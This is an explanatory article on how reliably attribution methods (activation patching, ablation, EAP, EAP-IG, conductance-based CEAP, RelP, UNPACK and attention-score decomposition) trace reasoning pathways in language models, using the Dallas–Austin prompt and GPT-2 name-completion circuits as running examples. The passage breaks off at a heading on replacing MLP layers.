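# How reliable are attribution methods that trace reasoning pathways in pretrained language models?

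## What does it mean to trace a reasoning pathway inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers choose the training procedure, but not the internal steps that the model learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps. Attribution methods, which are among their main tools, give each internal part of a model, and each link between parts, a score that estimates how much it contributes to a chosen answer. Researchers then interpret the highest-scoring parts as the model's pathway to that answer.

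A standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". A person would go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, though "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model might take the same two steps, or it might have memorised the completion from similar sentences in training, with no hidden step to find. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate side by side. Their best evidence is that the model answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed its internal signals for Texas and switched on those they had found for California in a matching prompt about Oakland. The Dallas prompt is one of their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying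 insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Tracing concerns the computation behind each word a model writes. Whether the reasoning the model writes out for its user accurately describes how it reached the answer is a separate question, and the two may differ. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to think step by step, and found that the answer to simple factual questions was usually readable in its internal state before it had written any reasoning.

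### The parts of a transformer

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, for example, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

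Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the final token "is" can bring in something that earlier layers stored at "Dallas". Heads can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back in. If *r*ᵢ is the residual stream after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ the summed output of the layer's heads and *m*ᵢ the output of its MLP, then

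*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

Because of these additions, a logit is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token, apart from a rescaling just before the end, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. "This head adds 0.3 to the logit for Austin" therefore has a literal meaning, but it covers only direct contributions. Computation at the Dallas position adds nothing directly to the next-word logits, because the model takes those from the final position, but it can still affect them greatly through later components that use its output.

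Researchers treat the model as a graph to account for indirect influence. The nodes are the model's parts, and an edge runs from one node to any later node that takes in its output. A circuit is a small subgraph that is thought to carry out one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe an early and much-studied example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

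Researchers choose how fine the nodes are. A node can be a whole MLP layer, a single neuron or a feature, which is a direction in the model's activity that is meant to represent one concept and is usually identified by a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. On a version of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, their method returned 257 neurons with high attribution scores. From these, they picked out 23 by hand whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different kind of node. The agreement is striking, but it rests on fewer than a tenth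 of the neurons that the method returned.

### Activation patching in three runs

An activation is the value that a node takes on a given input. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. It needs a clean input, which calls for the answer under study, and a corrupted input, a matched prompt altered so that the answer changes. For the Dallas prompt the natural corruption is to write "Oakland" instead, which makes the right answer "Sacramento". The outcome measure is the gap between two logits, Austin's minus Sacramento's. With invented numbers, an experiment on one node might go like this:

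| Run | Logit for Austin | Logit for Sacramento | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt (Dallas) | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Corrupted prompt (Oakland) | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Clean prompt, with one activation from the Oakland run | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Changing the whole prompt moves the gap by 8, and changing only this node's activation moves it by 6, so the node accounts for about three quarters of the change. If the patched gap had been +3.8, the node would have accounted for 2.5%. Repeating the third run for every node of interest gives a map of scores.

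Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit gap to a probability because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The gap is also unaffected by anything that raises both cities' logits equally. But it can shrink because the patch raised Sacramento's logit, lowered Austin's, or damaged the model in general, so the two logits are also worth checking separately.

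Patching can also place a clean activation in the corrupted run. Corrupting a node in the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring a node in the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, if an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one achieves nothing. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the output back. A null result is therefore easy to misread, since the patched node may have held half of what the output required. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it states that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else.

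Zahedi and colleagues ran the Dallas and Oakland experiment in Gemma-3-4B, patching the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. Patching the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, and patching the final token changed it only from layer 25 on, so the information that decides the answer moves from the city token to the final token at about that depth. A tool that decodes a residual stream into words showed "Texas" at both positions. Replacing only the Texas component with another state's at the city token gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities, but the same edit at the final token worked in at most 8%. A map of what is readable would therefore include Texas at both positions, although the model seems to compute the capital only from the one at the city token.

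### Ablation, and two grades for a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate parts of the model, which means overwriting each part's activation to remove the information it carries. They can use several kinds of replacement values, and the choice affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, but the component may never output zero, and later components may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used their own task sentences, the average would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is much of the information the circuit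 needs.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a part's value with the one it takes on a matched prompt, as in the patching example. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) build their tests on it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, partly because each part then only takes values that it would really have on some input. However, the choice of matched prompt largely determines what the test can detect. Swapping Dallas for Oakland leaves the request for a capital unchanged, so a neuron that prepares the model to name a capital has nearly the same activation in both runs. It scores near zero, even if the model would fail without it. Finding that neuron requires a different matched prompt, such as one about the state's largest city.

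Researchers disagree about which replacement is best. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments patching made good scores easier to reach but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. The paper acknowledges that mean ablation can push the model into unnatural states and remove variation it relies on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the replacement value as one of six choices that make up an ablation, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and at which tokens.

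Once that is settled, a circuit gets two grades. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The ideal is 1, and 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with every part ablated. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is ablated, and there the ideal is 0. (The word has a stricter sense too. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), as in Wang and colleagues' original proposal, a complete circuit must behave like the full model after any further part is knocked out of both.)

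Both measures are needed because a circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a model has two separate routes to "Austin", either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only one route has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But when that circuit is ablated, the other route still produces the answer, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. Some circuits do well on both measures, at least for simple behaviours. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues came close to the ideal values with about 200 neurons.

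### Noise and distributed reasoning

The other 234 neurons on Arora and colleagues' map of the Dallas question may be noise, meaning scores or links that do not reflect the model's causal use of a part for this behaviour. Or they may be a sign of distributed reasoning, meaning computation that depends on many parts. The literature has no settled vocabulary for this distinction, and "noise" and "distributed reasoning" each cover at least three different situations.

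Noise can be *estimation error*, where a score misses the effect it approximates. Patching thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients, and the estimate can be wrong even for a single prompt. Noise can also be *sampling variation*, where the scores change with the prompts chosen. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for one copying task from the same model, using the same kind of input. The circuits had different edges but appeared to carry out the same computation in functional tests. A third kind of noise is *irrelevant links*, which exist and carry information but play no part in the behaviour. The copy of "Texas" at Gemma's final token looks irrelevant in this sense, at least for producing "Austin".

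Distributed reasoning may mean that many parts *contribute additively*, each supplying a little of the total. The residual stream makes this easy because everything in it is a sum. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, probably gives an example. A circuit of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the behaviour, while one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A random set of heads fell far short, so the behaviour depends on which heads are included. The larger circuit's advantage over the intact model suggests that some of the heads left out were suppressing the answer.

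*Backup parts* can make another part's contribution look smaller than it is. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that do not normally copy the name to the output but start to do so when the regular heads are knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that contributes 1.0 to the logit gap would then appear to contribute 0.3, although the score would correctly measure the effect of removing that head alone.

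Finally, the model may take *different routes for different prompts*. Zahedi and colleagues also tested cities outside the United States, asking for the capital of the country each city is in. For US cities, the state became readable at the final token before the capital did in 92% of cases. For foreign cities, the capital became readable at the same time as the country, or earlier, in 77% of cases, as we would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. Replacing the country at the city token still redirected 98% of the answers, so the model does not rely on any such shortcut alone. But if routes do differ, averaging over prompts mixes them. A part that is essential for half the prompts and idle for the rest gets half the score it would get on the prompts that need it, and the combined map shows more parts than the model uses on any one prompt.

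We can't distinguish these situations from a list of scores alone. For example, if the logit gap is 4, a map with 200 neurons that each score 0.02 is consistent with three cases. Each neuron may really supply 0.02, in which case ablating all of them together reduces the gap to zero. The true effects may all be zero and the scores may be estimation error, in which case the same ablation does nothing. Or the neurons may back one another up, so that removing any one reduces the gap by 0.02 but removing a few dozen makes the answer wrong.

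The Dallas circuit in Llama is a small example of the problem. A neuron needed a score of only 0.5% of the sum of the model's top five logits to be included. Arora and colleagues tested six hand-picked groups of neurons by multiplying each group's activations by a constant and checking whether the model's top prediction changed. It changed for every group except one, which consisted of six neurons associated with the general idea of a state. Those neurons may be irrelevant to the answer, or other neurons may compensate for them. They may also have a real effect that is too small to change the top prediction, which is all the test recorded.

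## How are the scores on a pathway computed?

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the compute needed to patch every component grows in proportion to the number of components, which can make it impractical in the largest models.

A model has far more edges than nodes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Most of them exist because each head uses the residual stream to compute three things: a *query* at its own position, and a *key* and a *value* at every position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines how much attention the head pays to a position, and the value is the information it copies from there. An earlier component can affect each of the three separately, so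 it has three edges into every later head. In GPT-2 small, 31,320 edges end at a head, 1,014 at an MLP and 157 at the logits.

Testing every edge takes one forward pass (a run from text to logits) per edge and per pair of prompts. With 1,000 pairs, that is more than 32 million passes for one behaviour in a very small model. ACDC, a search method from 2023, removes edges one at a time and leaves each one out if the output measure stays within a set tolerance, but it still needs a run for each edge it tests. The most widely used methods now replace these runs with estimates.

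### One gradient for every edge

The estimates come from gradients. The gradient of the logit gap with respect to an activation is the rate at which the gap changes when that activation changes and all others at the same depth stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train models, computes this rate for every activation in one backward pass from the output to the input. This pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

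Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using these rates to predict what patching would do. Let *z* be a node's activation on the clean input, *z*′ its activation on the corrupted input, and *M* the logit gap. If *M* changed along a straight line as the activation moved from *z* to *z*′, then

*M*(patched) ≈ *M*(clean) + (*z*′ − *z*) · ∂*M*/∂*z*.

The patch is therefore predicted to lower *M* by (*z* − *z*′) · ∂*M*/∂*z*, the activation difference times a gradient. Nanda calculates that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head separately at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it 30,000 times faster.

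In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from node *u* to node *v* is

*s*(*u* → *v*) = (*z*ᵤ − *z*′ᵤ) · ∂*M*/∂(input of *v*).

The formula works because *v*'s input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so a change in *u*'s output along this edge changes *v*'s input by the same amount. In an invented two-dimensional example, if the head's output differs between the two prompts by (2, −1) and the gradient at *v*'s input is (0.3, 0.1), the edge scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The method therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would cause a drop of half a logit.

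EAP needs two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, and one backward pass. In GPT-2 small, these passes produce 157 activation differences and 445 gradients at each token position, which are enough to score all 32,491 edges because each edge's score combines one difference with one gradient. Researchers then average the scores over many pairs of prompts.

Scores of this kind can be added within a layer. For example, the scores of all heads in layer 7 sum to the score of that layer's whole attention output. But Nanda notes that it makes no sense to add the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8, because the later head's activation difference may already include some of the earlier head's influence. Adding up scores along a pathway can therefore count the same effect more than once.

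Nanda recommended using the technique for exploration, with the estimates used to pick candidates and then patching used to measure those candidates' real effects. A false negative does more harm than a false positive here, because the follow-up patching will show that a candidate is unimportant but won't find an important part that the estimates missed. The follow-up matters because Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with real patching effects in a small model.

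### Averaging gradients along a path

A simple function shows how a single gradient can go wrong. Let

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As *x* increases from 0, *f* rises in step with it until both reach 1, and then *f* stays at 1 however large *x* becomes. Suppose that *x* is 0 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one. Patching would find an effect of *f*(2) − *f*(0) = 1.

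EAP takes its gradient on the clean input, where *f* is flat, so it gets 2 × 0 = 0 and misses the effect completely. Nanda's original version takes the gradient on the corrupted input, where the slope is 1, so it gets 2 × 1 = 2, which is double the true effect. The zero is the more worrying error for anyone tracing a pathway. When an activation has already pushed the answer as far as it can, the gradient there is flat, so a part that firmly settles the answer may get a score of zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes this as the known failure of EAP.

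Hanna and colleagues responded in 2024 with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring the words of an input. EAP-IG runs the model on a series of blends between the two prompts and averages the gradients. The blending happens in the token vectors at the bottom of the model, so the halfway point between Dallas and Oakland is a vector that no actual word produces. If *x* stands for the clean prompt's token vectors and *x*′ for the corrupted prompt's, the score with *m* steps is

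*s*(*u* → *v*) = (*z*ᵤ − *z*′ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*M*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))/∂(input of *v*), for *k* = 1 to *m*.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. With infinitely many steps, the average is therefore 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. With five steps, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

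Hanna and colleagues chose five steps because their circuits hardly improved beyond three. They suggest that they need fewer than the 20 to 300 steps usual in other uses of integrated gradients because a clean and a corrupted prompt lie closer together than, for example, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. Five steps require five forward and five backward passes, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompt. With one step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

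Another method, which averages only the gradients at the two ends, takes less compute, and EAP-IG beat it on just one of six tasks. This method also gives the right answer for *f*, but only because the bend is halfway along. If *x* ran from 0 to 4, the true effect would still be 1, but the method would give 2.

### Why KL divergence breaks EAP

The logit gap requires the researcher to name a right and a wrong answer. Many behaviours have no such pair, so some researchers prefer the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how much the patched model's probabilities for the next token differ from the original model's. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the patched one, the divergence equals Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

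The divergence is useless for EAP, as Syed and colleagues point out. EAP takes its gradient in the unaltered run, where the divergence is zero. The divergence can't go lower than that, so its gradient there is also zero, and every edge in the model would score exactly zero. Near this minimum, the divergence grows with the square of a small change, which a straight-line approximation can't capture.

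Real patching avoids this difficulty because it measures the divergence after a full-size change. EAP-IG also avoids it, since most of its gradients come from blended inputs, where the model's output already differs from the original. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that the computer sometimes rounds a tiny probability to exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite. This happened in Pythia-160M, a small open model, so the paper reports results for differences in logits or probabilities instead.

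### Weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved

EAP-IG moves the input from one prompt to the other in equal steps and gives the gradient at every step the same weight, even though an activation deep inside the model may change unevenly along the way. Wu and colleagues argue that this equal weighting is a mistake.

Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, feed one output, *M* = *a*² + 0.8*b*, where *a* = *x*² and *b* = *x*. As *x* moves from 0 to 1, the first term grows from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.8. Freezing *a* at its starting value would lower the final output by 1, and freezing *b* would lower it by 0.8, so *a* matters more.

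Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in *a*, which is 1, by the average of its gradient 2*a* along the path. Since *a* = *x*², that average is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, so *a* scores 0.67. The gradient for *b* is 0.8 throughout, so *b* scores 0.8 and the method wrongly ranks it above *a*.

The error arises because *a* barely moves at first, when its gradient is small, and does most of its moving near the end, when the gradient is large. Conductance corrects this by weighting each gradient by the distance that the activation actually covers at that point. If the path has *K* steps and *a*ᵏ is the activation at step *k*, the two scores are

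integrated gradients: (*a*ᴷ − *a*⁰) · (1/*K*) Σₖ ∂*M*(*x*ᵏ)/∂*a*

conductance: Σₖ (*a*ᵏ⁺¹ − *a*ᵏ) · ∂*M*(*x*ᵏ)/∂*a*

with *k* running from 0 to *K* − 1 in both. With very small steps, the conductance of *a* becomes the integral of 2*a* over *a* itself, from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1. Splitting the path into quarters shows where the two methods part (figures rounded):

| Stretch of *x* | Movement of *a* | Credit by integrated gradients | Credit by conductance |
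|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Whole path | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Wu and colleagues call their method CEAP, for conductance-based EAP. They prove that conductance has *additive order preservation*, which means that when an output is a sum of separate branches, one branch gets a larger score (ignoring sign) than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. Integrated gradients does not have this property. Conductance does because the branches only add, so the gradient for each branch depends on that branch alone, and integrating that gradient as the branch changes gives exactly the change in output that the branch causes.

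For the negative half of the theorem, a single counterexample is enough, and the function *M* above would serve. Theirs fails in the opposite direction, by giving too much credit to the weaker branch. That branch moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 2/3, but integrated gradients multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, more than the score of 1 for a branch whose true effect is 1. (The values in the published proof are three times too large, which doesn't affect the order.)

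The theorem shows that conductance scores preserve the order, but not that their sizes are right, since squaring every score would also preserve the order. It also covers only branches that add without interacting. This case is relevant because the residual stream is a sum, but later layers combine its terms in ways other than addition. The theorem does not cover a backup head that starts working only when another head fails. Wu and colleagues reply that any function looks like a sum of branches for small enough changes, so there is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it fails on sums.

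Conductance scores are also easier to interpret because each is a share of a known total. If every path through the model to the output crosses a set of edges exactly once, the conductance scores of those edges add up to the total change in the output. In the example, the conductance scores add up to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, the full change in *M*, while the scores from integrated gradients add up to only 1.47.

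Each step of CEAP takes as much compute as a step of EAP-IG. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both, forty times as many as Hanna and colleagues, but this still requires far fewer passes than one per edge. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CEAP's circuits varied less than or about as much as EAP-IG's across samples of prompts, but were not consistently more faithful.

Blending each activation directly, instead of blending the prompts, also gets the second example right. Moving *a* itself from 0 to 1 at a steady pace again gives 1. Hanna and colleagues point out that changing an early activation disturbs all the later ones, so this method must process the layers one after another, and the computation it needs grows with the depth of the model.

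### Simplifying the model before taking the gradient

Relevance patching, or RelP, goes back to a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, argue that gradients in deep networks are noisy because of particular operations, and that it is better to change how those operations pass credit backwards than to average over many noisy gradients. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at about the same time and used it for their Dallas circuit in Llama, describe it as taking an ordinary gradient in a simplified copy of the model. On the prompt under study, the copy produces exactly the same output, but it holds certain quantities constant:

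| Operation | Formula | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | *x* divided by its overall size | holds the size constant |
| Activation function in an MLP (SiLU) | *x* · σ(*x*) | holds the gate σ(*x*) constant |
| Attention | Σ *A* · *v*, over earlier positions | holds the attention weights *A* constant |
| Product of two signals | *g* · *u* | halves the gradient to each |

The score is then the activation difference times this modified gradient. Like EAP, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

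Each rule prevents credit from being lost or created. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, so making the whole vector 10% larger leaves the output unchanged. As a result, if we multiply each number in the vector by its ordinary gradient, the products sum to about zero, even if the vector determines the answer. If we instead treat the vector's size as a constant when computing the gradient, the products sum to the output.

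The gate rule has a similar purpose. At *x* = 2, σ(*x*) is 0.88 and SiLU outputs 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09 rather than 0.88 because raising *x* also opens the gate further. Multiplying that gradient by *x* gives 2.18, which is more than the output. Holding the gate constant makes the gradient 0.88, and the product is then 1.76, equal to the output.

Products need their own rule because multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns the whole result to both factors. If *g* = 3 and *u* = 4, the product is 12. The gradient with respect to *g* is 4, so *g* gets a score of 3 × 4 = 12, and *u* gets 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 24. Halving the scores gives 6 to each. These products occur throughout recent models such as Llama, whose MLPs multiply two signals inside every neuron.

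The two worked examples show the advantages of the different methods. In both, the clean input is at the upper end of the path, and the path methods take many small steps.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example 1 (true effect 1) | Example 2 (true effects 1 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | one per edge | none | 1 | 1 and 0.8 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 0.8 |
| EAP-IG, *m* steps | *m* + 1 | *m* | 1 | 0.67 and 0.8 |
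| CEAP, *K* steps | *K* + 1 | *K* | 1 | 1 and 0.8 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0.8 |

RelP gets the second example right with one gradient, because *a*² is a product of *a* with itself and the halving rule applies. This is partly luck, because *a* starts from zero. If *a* went from 1 to 2, the true change would be 3 and RelP would give 2. RelP fails on the first example in the same way as EAP. If a ReLU is switched off on the clean input, its gate is zero, and holding the gate at zero makes RelP miss any change in the output from before the gate closed. The problem is milder in newer models that use SiLU, whose gate never closes completely. RelP fixes several faults of the plain gradient, but it still uses the gradient at a single point.

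*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the family of methods from which RelP takes its rules. These methods have several rules for the same operation. Ordinary linear layers alone have a plain rule, one that reduces noise and one that favours positive contributions. Different rules give different scores, and it is hard to say which is correct. A patching score, by contrast, has a clear meaning because it is the result of an experiment.

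RelP can also work without a corrupted prompt. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question this way, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which compares the activation with zero. Neurons that prepare the model to name a capital can then score highly, whereas a comparison with the Oakland prompt would miss them. The Llama circuit includes a group of these neurons.

One neuron can influence another directly or through the MLPs between them. If the gradient flows through those MLPs, the score for an edge between two neurons covers the total effect, and blocking it there leaves only the direct effect. Arora and colleagues block it, because an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that also included the effect passing through "Texas" would make the middle step look unnecessary. Scoring every pair of neurons in the model was still infeasible, so on the grammar task where they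 tested their edges, they first kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which left up to 500,000 possible edges.

### From a list of scores to a connected circuit

A ranked list of edges is not yet a circuit. EAP originally kept the edges with the highest scores, but these may not join up. Consider a small graph with five edges:

- input → X: 0.3
- X → output: 0.9
- input → W: 0.4
- W → Y: 0.8
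- Y → output: 0.05

With a budget of three edges, we keep the top three: X → output, W → Y and input → W. X then receives nothing from the input, and Y has no connection to the output, so removing dead ends removes all three edges.

Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search that starts at the output. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node at the edge's other end. Here it adds X → output, then input → X, then Y → output. A final clean-up removes Y, which has no incoming edge in the circuit, and leaves a working route through X. The search can add the strong edge W → Y only after it has added the weak edge Y → output, so the resulting pathway depends on the order of the search as well as on the scores.

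An edge's score is positive if the edge supports the answer and negative if it works against it, like the heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the logit of the correct name. Ranking edges by signed score gives a circuit that performs well, sometimes better than the whole model. Ranking by absolute value keeps strongly negative edges too, which Hanna and colleagues prefer because those edges are also part of the model's behaviour. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by absolute value can include too many negative edges, so they reserve a fixed proportion of the circuit for positive ones. The best proportion differs between models and tasks, so users have to tune it each time.

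Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score within the budget. The resulting circuits had higher total scores but were hardly more faithful. Combined with the reserved proportion, this method reduced the average distance from perfect faithfulness from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For Gemma 2, on the same task, the distance grew from 0.0658 to 0.0760. They conclude that the scores probably differ from the edges' real importance, in which case a better search only maximizes the total of inaccurate scores.

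A deeper problem is that these methods choose edges one by one, even though a pathway is a chain of edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an alternative by Brunello and colleagues that scores a complete route from input to output by removing only the messages that travel along it. The older methods are still the usual starting point. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and several others among its stable methods, so users can compare the circuits that different methods find.

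### What freezing attention hides

When RelP holds attention weights constant, it traces the information a head moves but not what determined where the head attended. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so every edge into a query or key scores zero. On the GPT-2 small graph, that would be 20,880 of the 32,491 edges. EAP, EAP-IG and CEAP can give these edges nonzero scores because their gradients also pass through the attention weights.

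The omission would affect a central step in the name-completion circuit. Some heads steer attention away from the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. With attention frozen, the map could show that a head copied "Mary", but the link that made the head attend to "Mary" rather than "John" would score zero.

Chen and colleagues try to keep that link without gradients or patching. Their algorithm, UNPACK, needs only one forward pass. It treats attention heads and MLPs as lookups that select entries and add up their contents. A head's entries are earlier positions, and an MLP's entries are neurons. UNPACK holds the selections constant, starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit, and works backwards. It divides a component's credit among the entries that component selected, then divides each entry's share among the earlier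 components that helped build it. At a head, it gives a third of the credit each to the query, key and value.

On 100 name-completion prompts, UNPACK found the known link between the attention-steering heads and the queries of the heads that copy the name. When it traced back from the copying heads, the steering heads appeared among the query inputs every time, typically ranked first, but among the key inputs only 48% of the time, typically ranked tenth. Because the equal split into thirds is a convention rather than a property of the model, UNPACK can't show how much the query mattered compared with the value, only which components built the query.

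Its scores also measure contribution, which can differ from causal effect. Components in the earliest layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including those that didn't call for the behaviour. Chen and colleagues could see this only after they replaced the repeated name with a third one, which removed the task. The components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 then appeared on the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of those in the earliest layer hardly changed. Without the second prompt, a reader of the map would have mistaken the earliest layer's constant credit for part of the reasoning.

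Freezing attention left gaps in the maps that researchers at Anthropic built of Claude 3.5 Haiku from learned features. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The map showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, which explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the map linked the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model had picked that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the missing information had made the maps useless for many prompts.

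They address this by breaking down the attention score itself. Before the softmax, the score between two positions has the form *q*ᵀ*Wk*, where *q* and *k* are the residual streams at the two positions and *W* is the head's fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of features, the score expands into one term for every pair of features, one from each position. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contributed most to the score.

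For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the option "1945". Kamath and colleagues confirmed its role by suppressing it there and injecting it at other options. In the Aunt Sally sentence, the heads responded to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt and uncle features only where they affected attention, the model stopped copying the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on between 3% and 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were needed when the attention patterns of the rest were frozen, which suggests that other heads would otherwise have compensated. Freezing attention can therefore also hide backup components by preventing them from responding.

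The breakdown explains a head's score for one position at a time, but because of the softmax, the attention a position receives also depends on the scores at other positions. A head may attend to "1945" because something there raises its score, or because something at "1776" and "1865" lowers theirs. The negative terms at those other positions show what lowers their scores, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the terms that matter, so for now someone has to look for them by hand.

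## What do attribution graphs built on a replacement model add, and what do they miss?

The maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku come from circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. EAP and its successors usually score a model's own parts, but a single head or MLP layer may have many unrelated functions. Circuit tracing first builds a more readable copy of the model, called a replacement model, and then computes attribution scores on the copy. The resulting *attribution graph* covers one prompt and the model's next token.

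### Replacing the MLP layers

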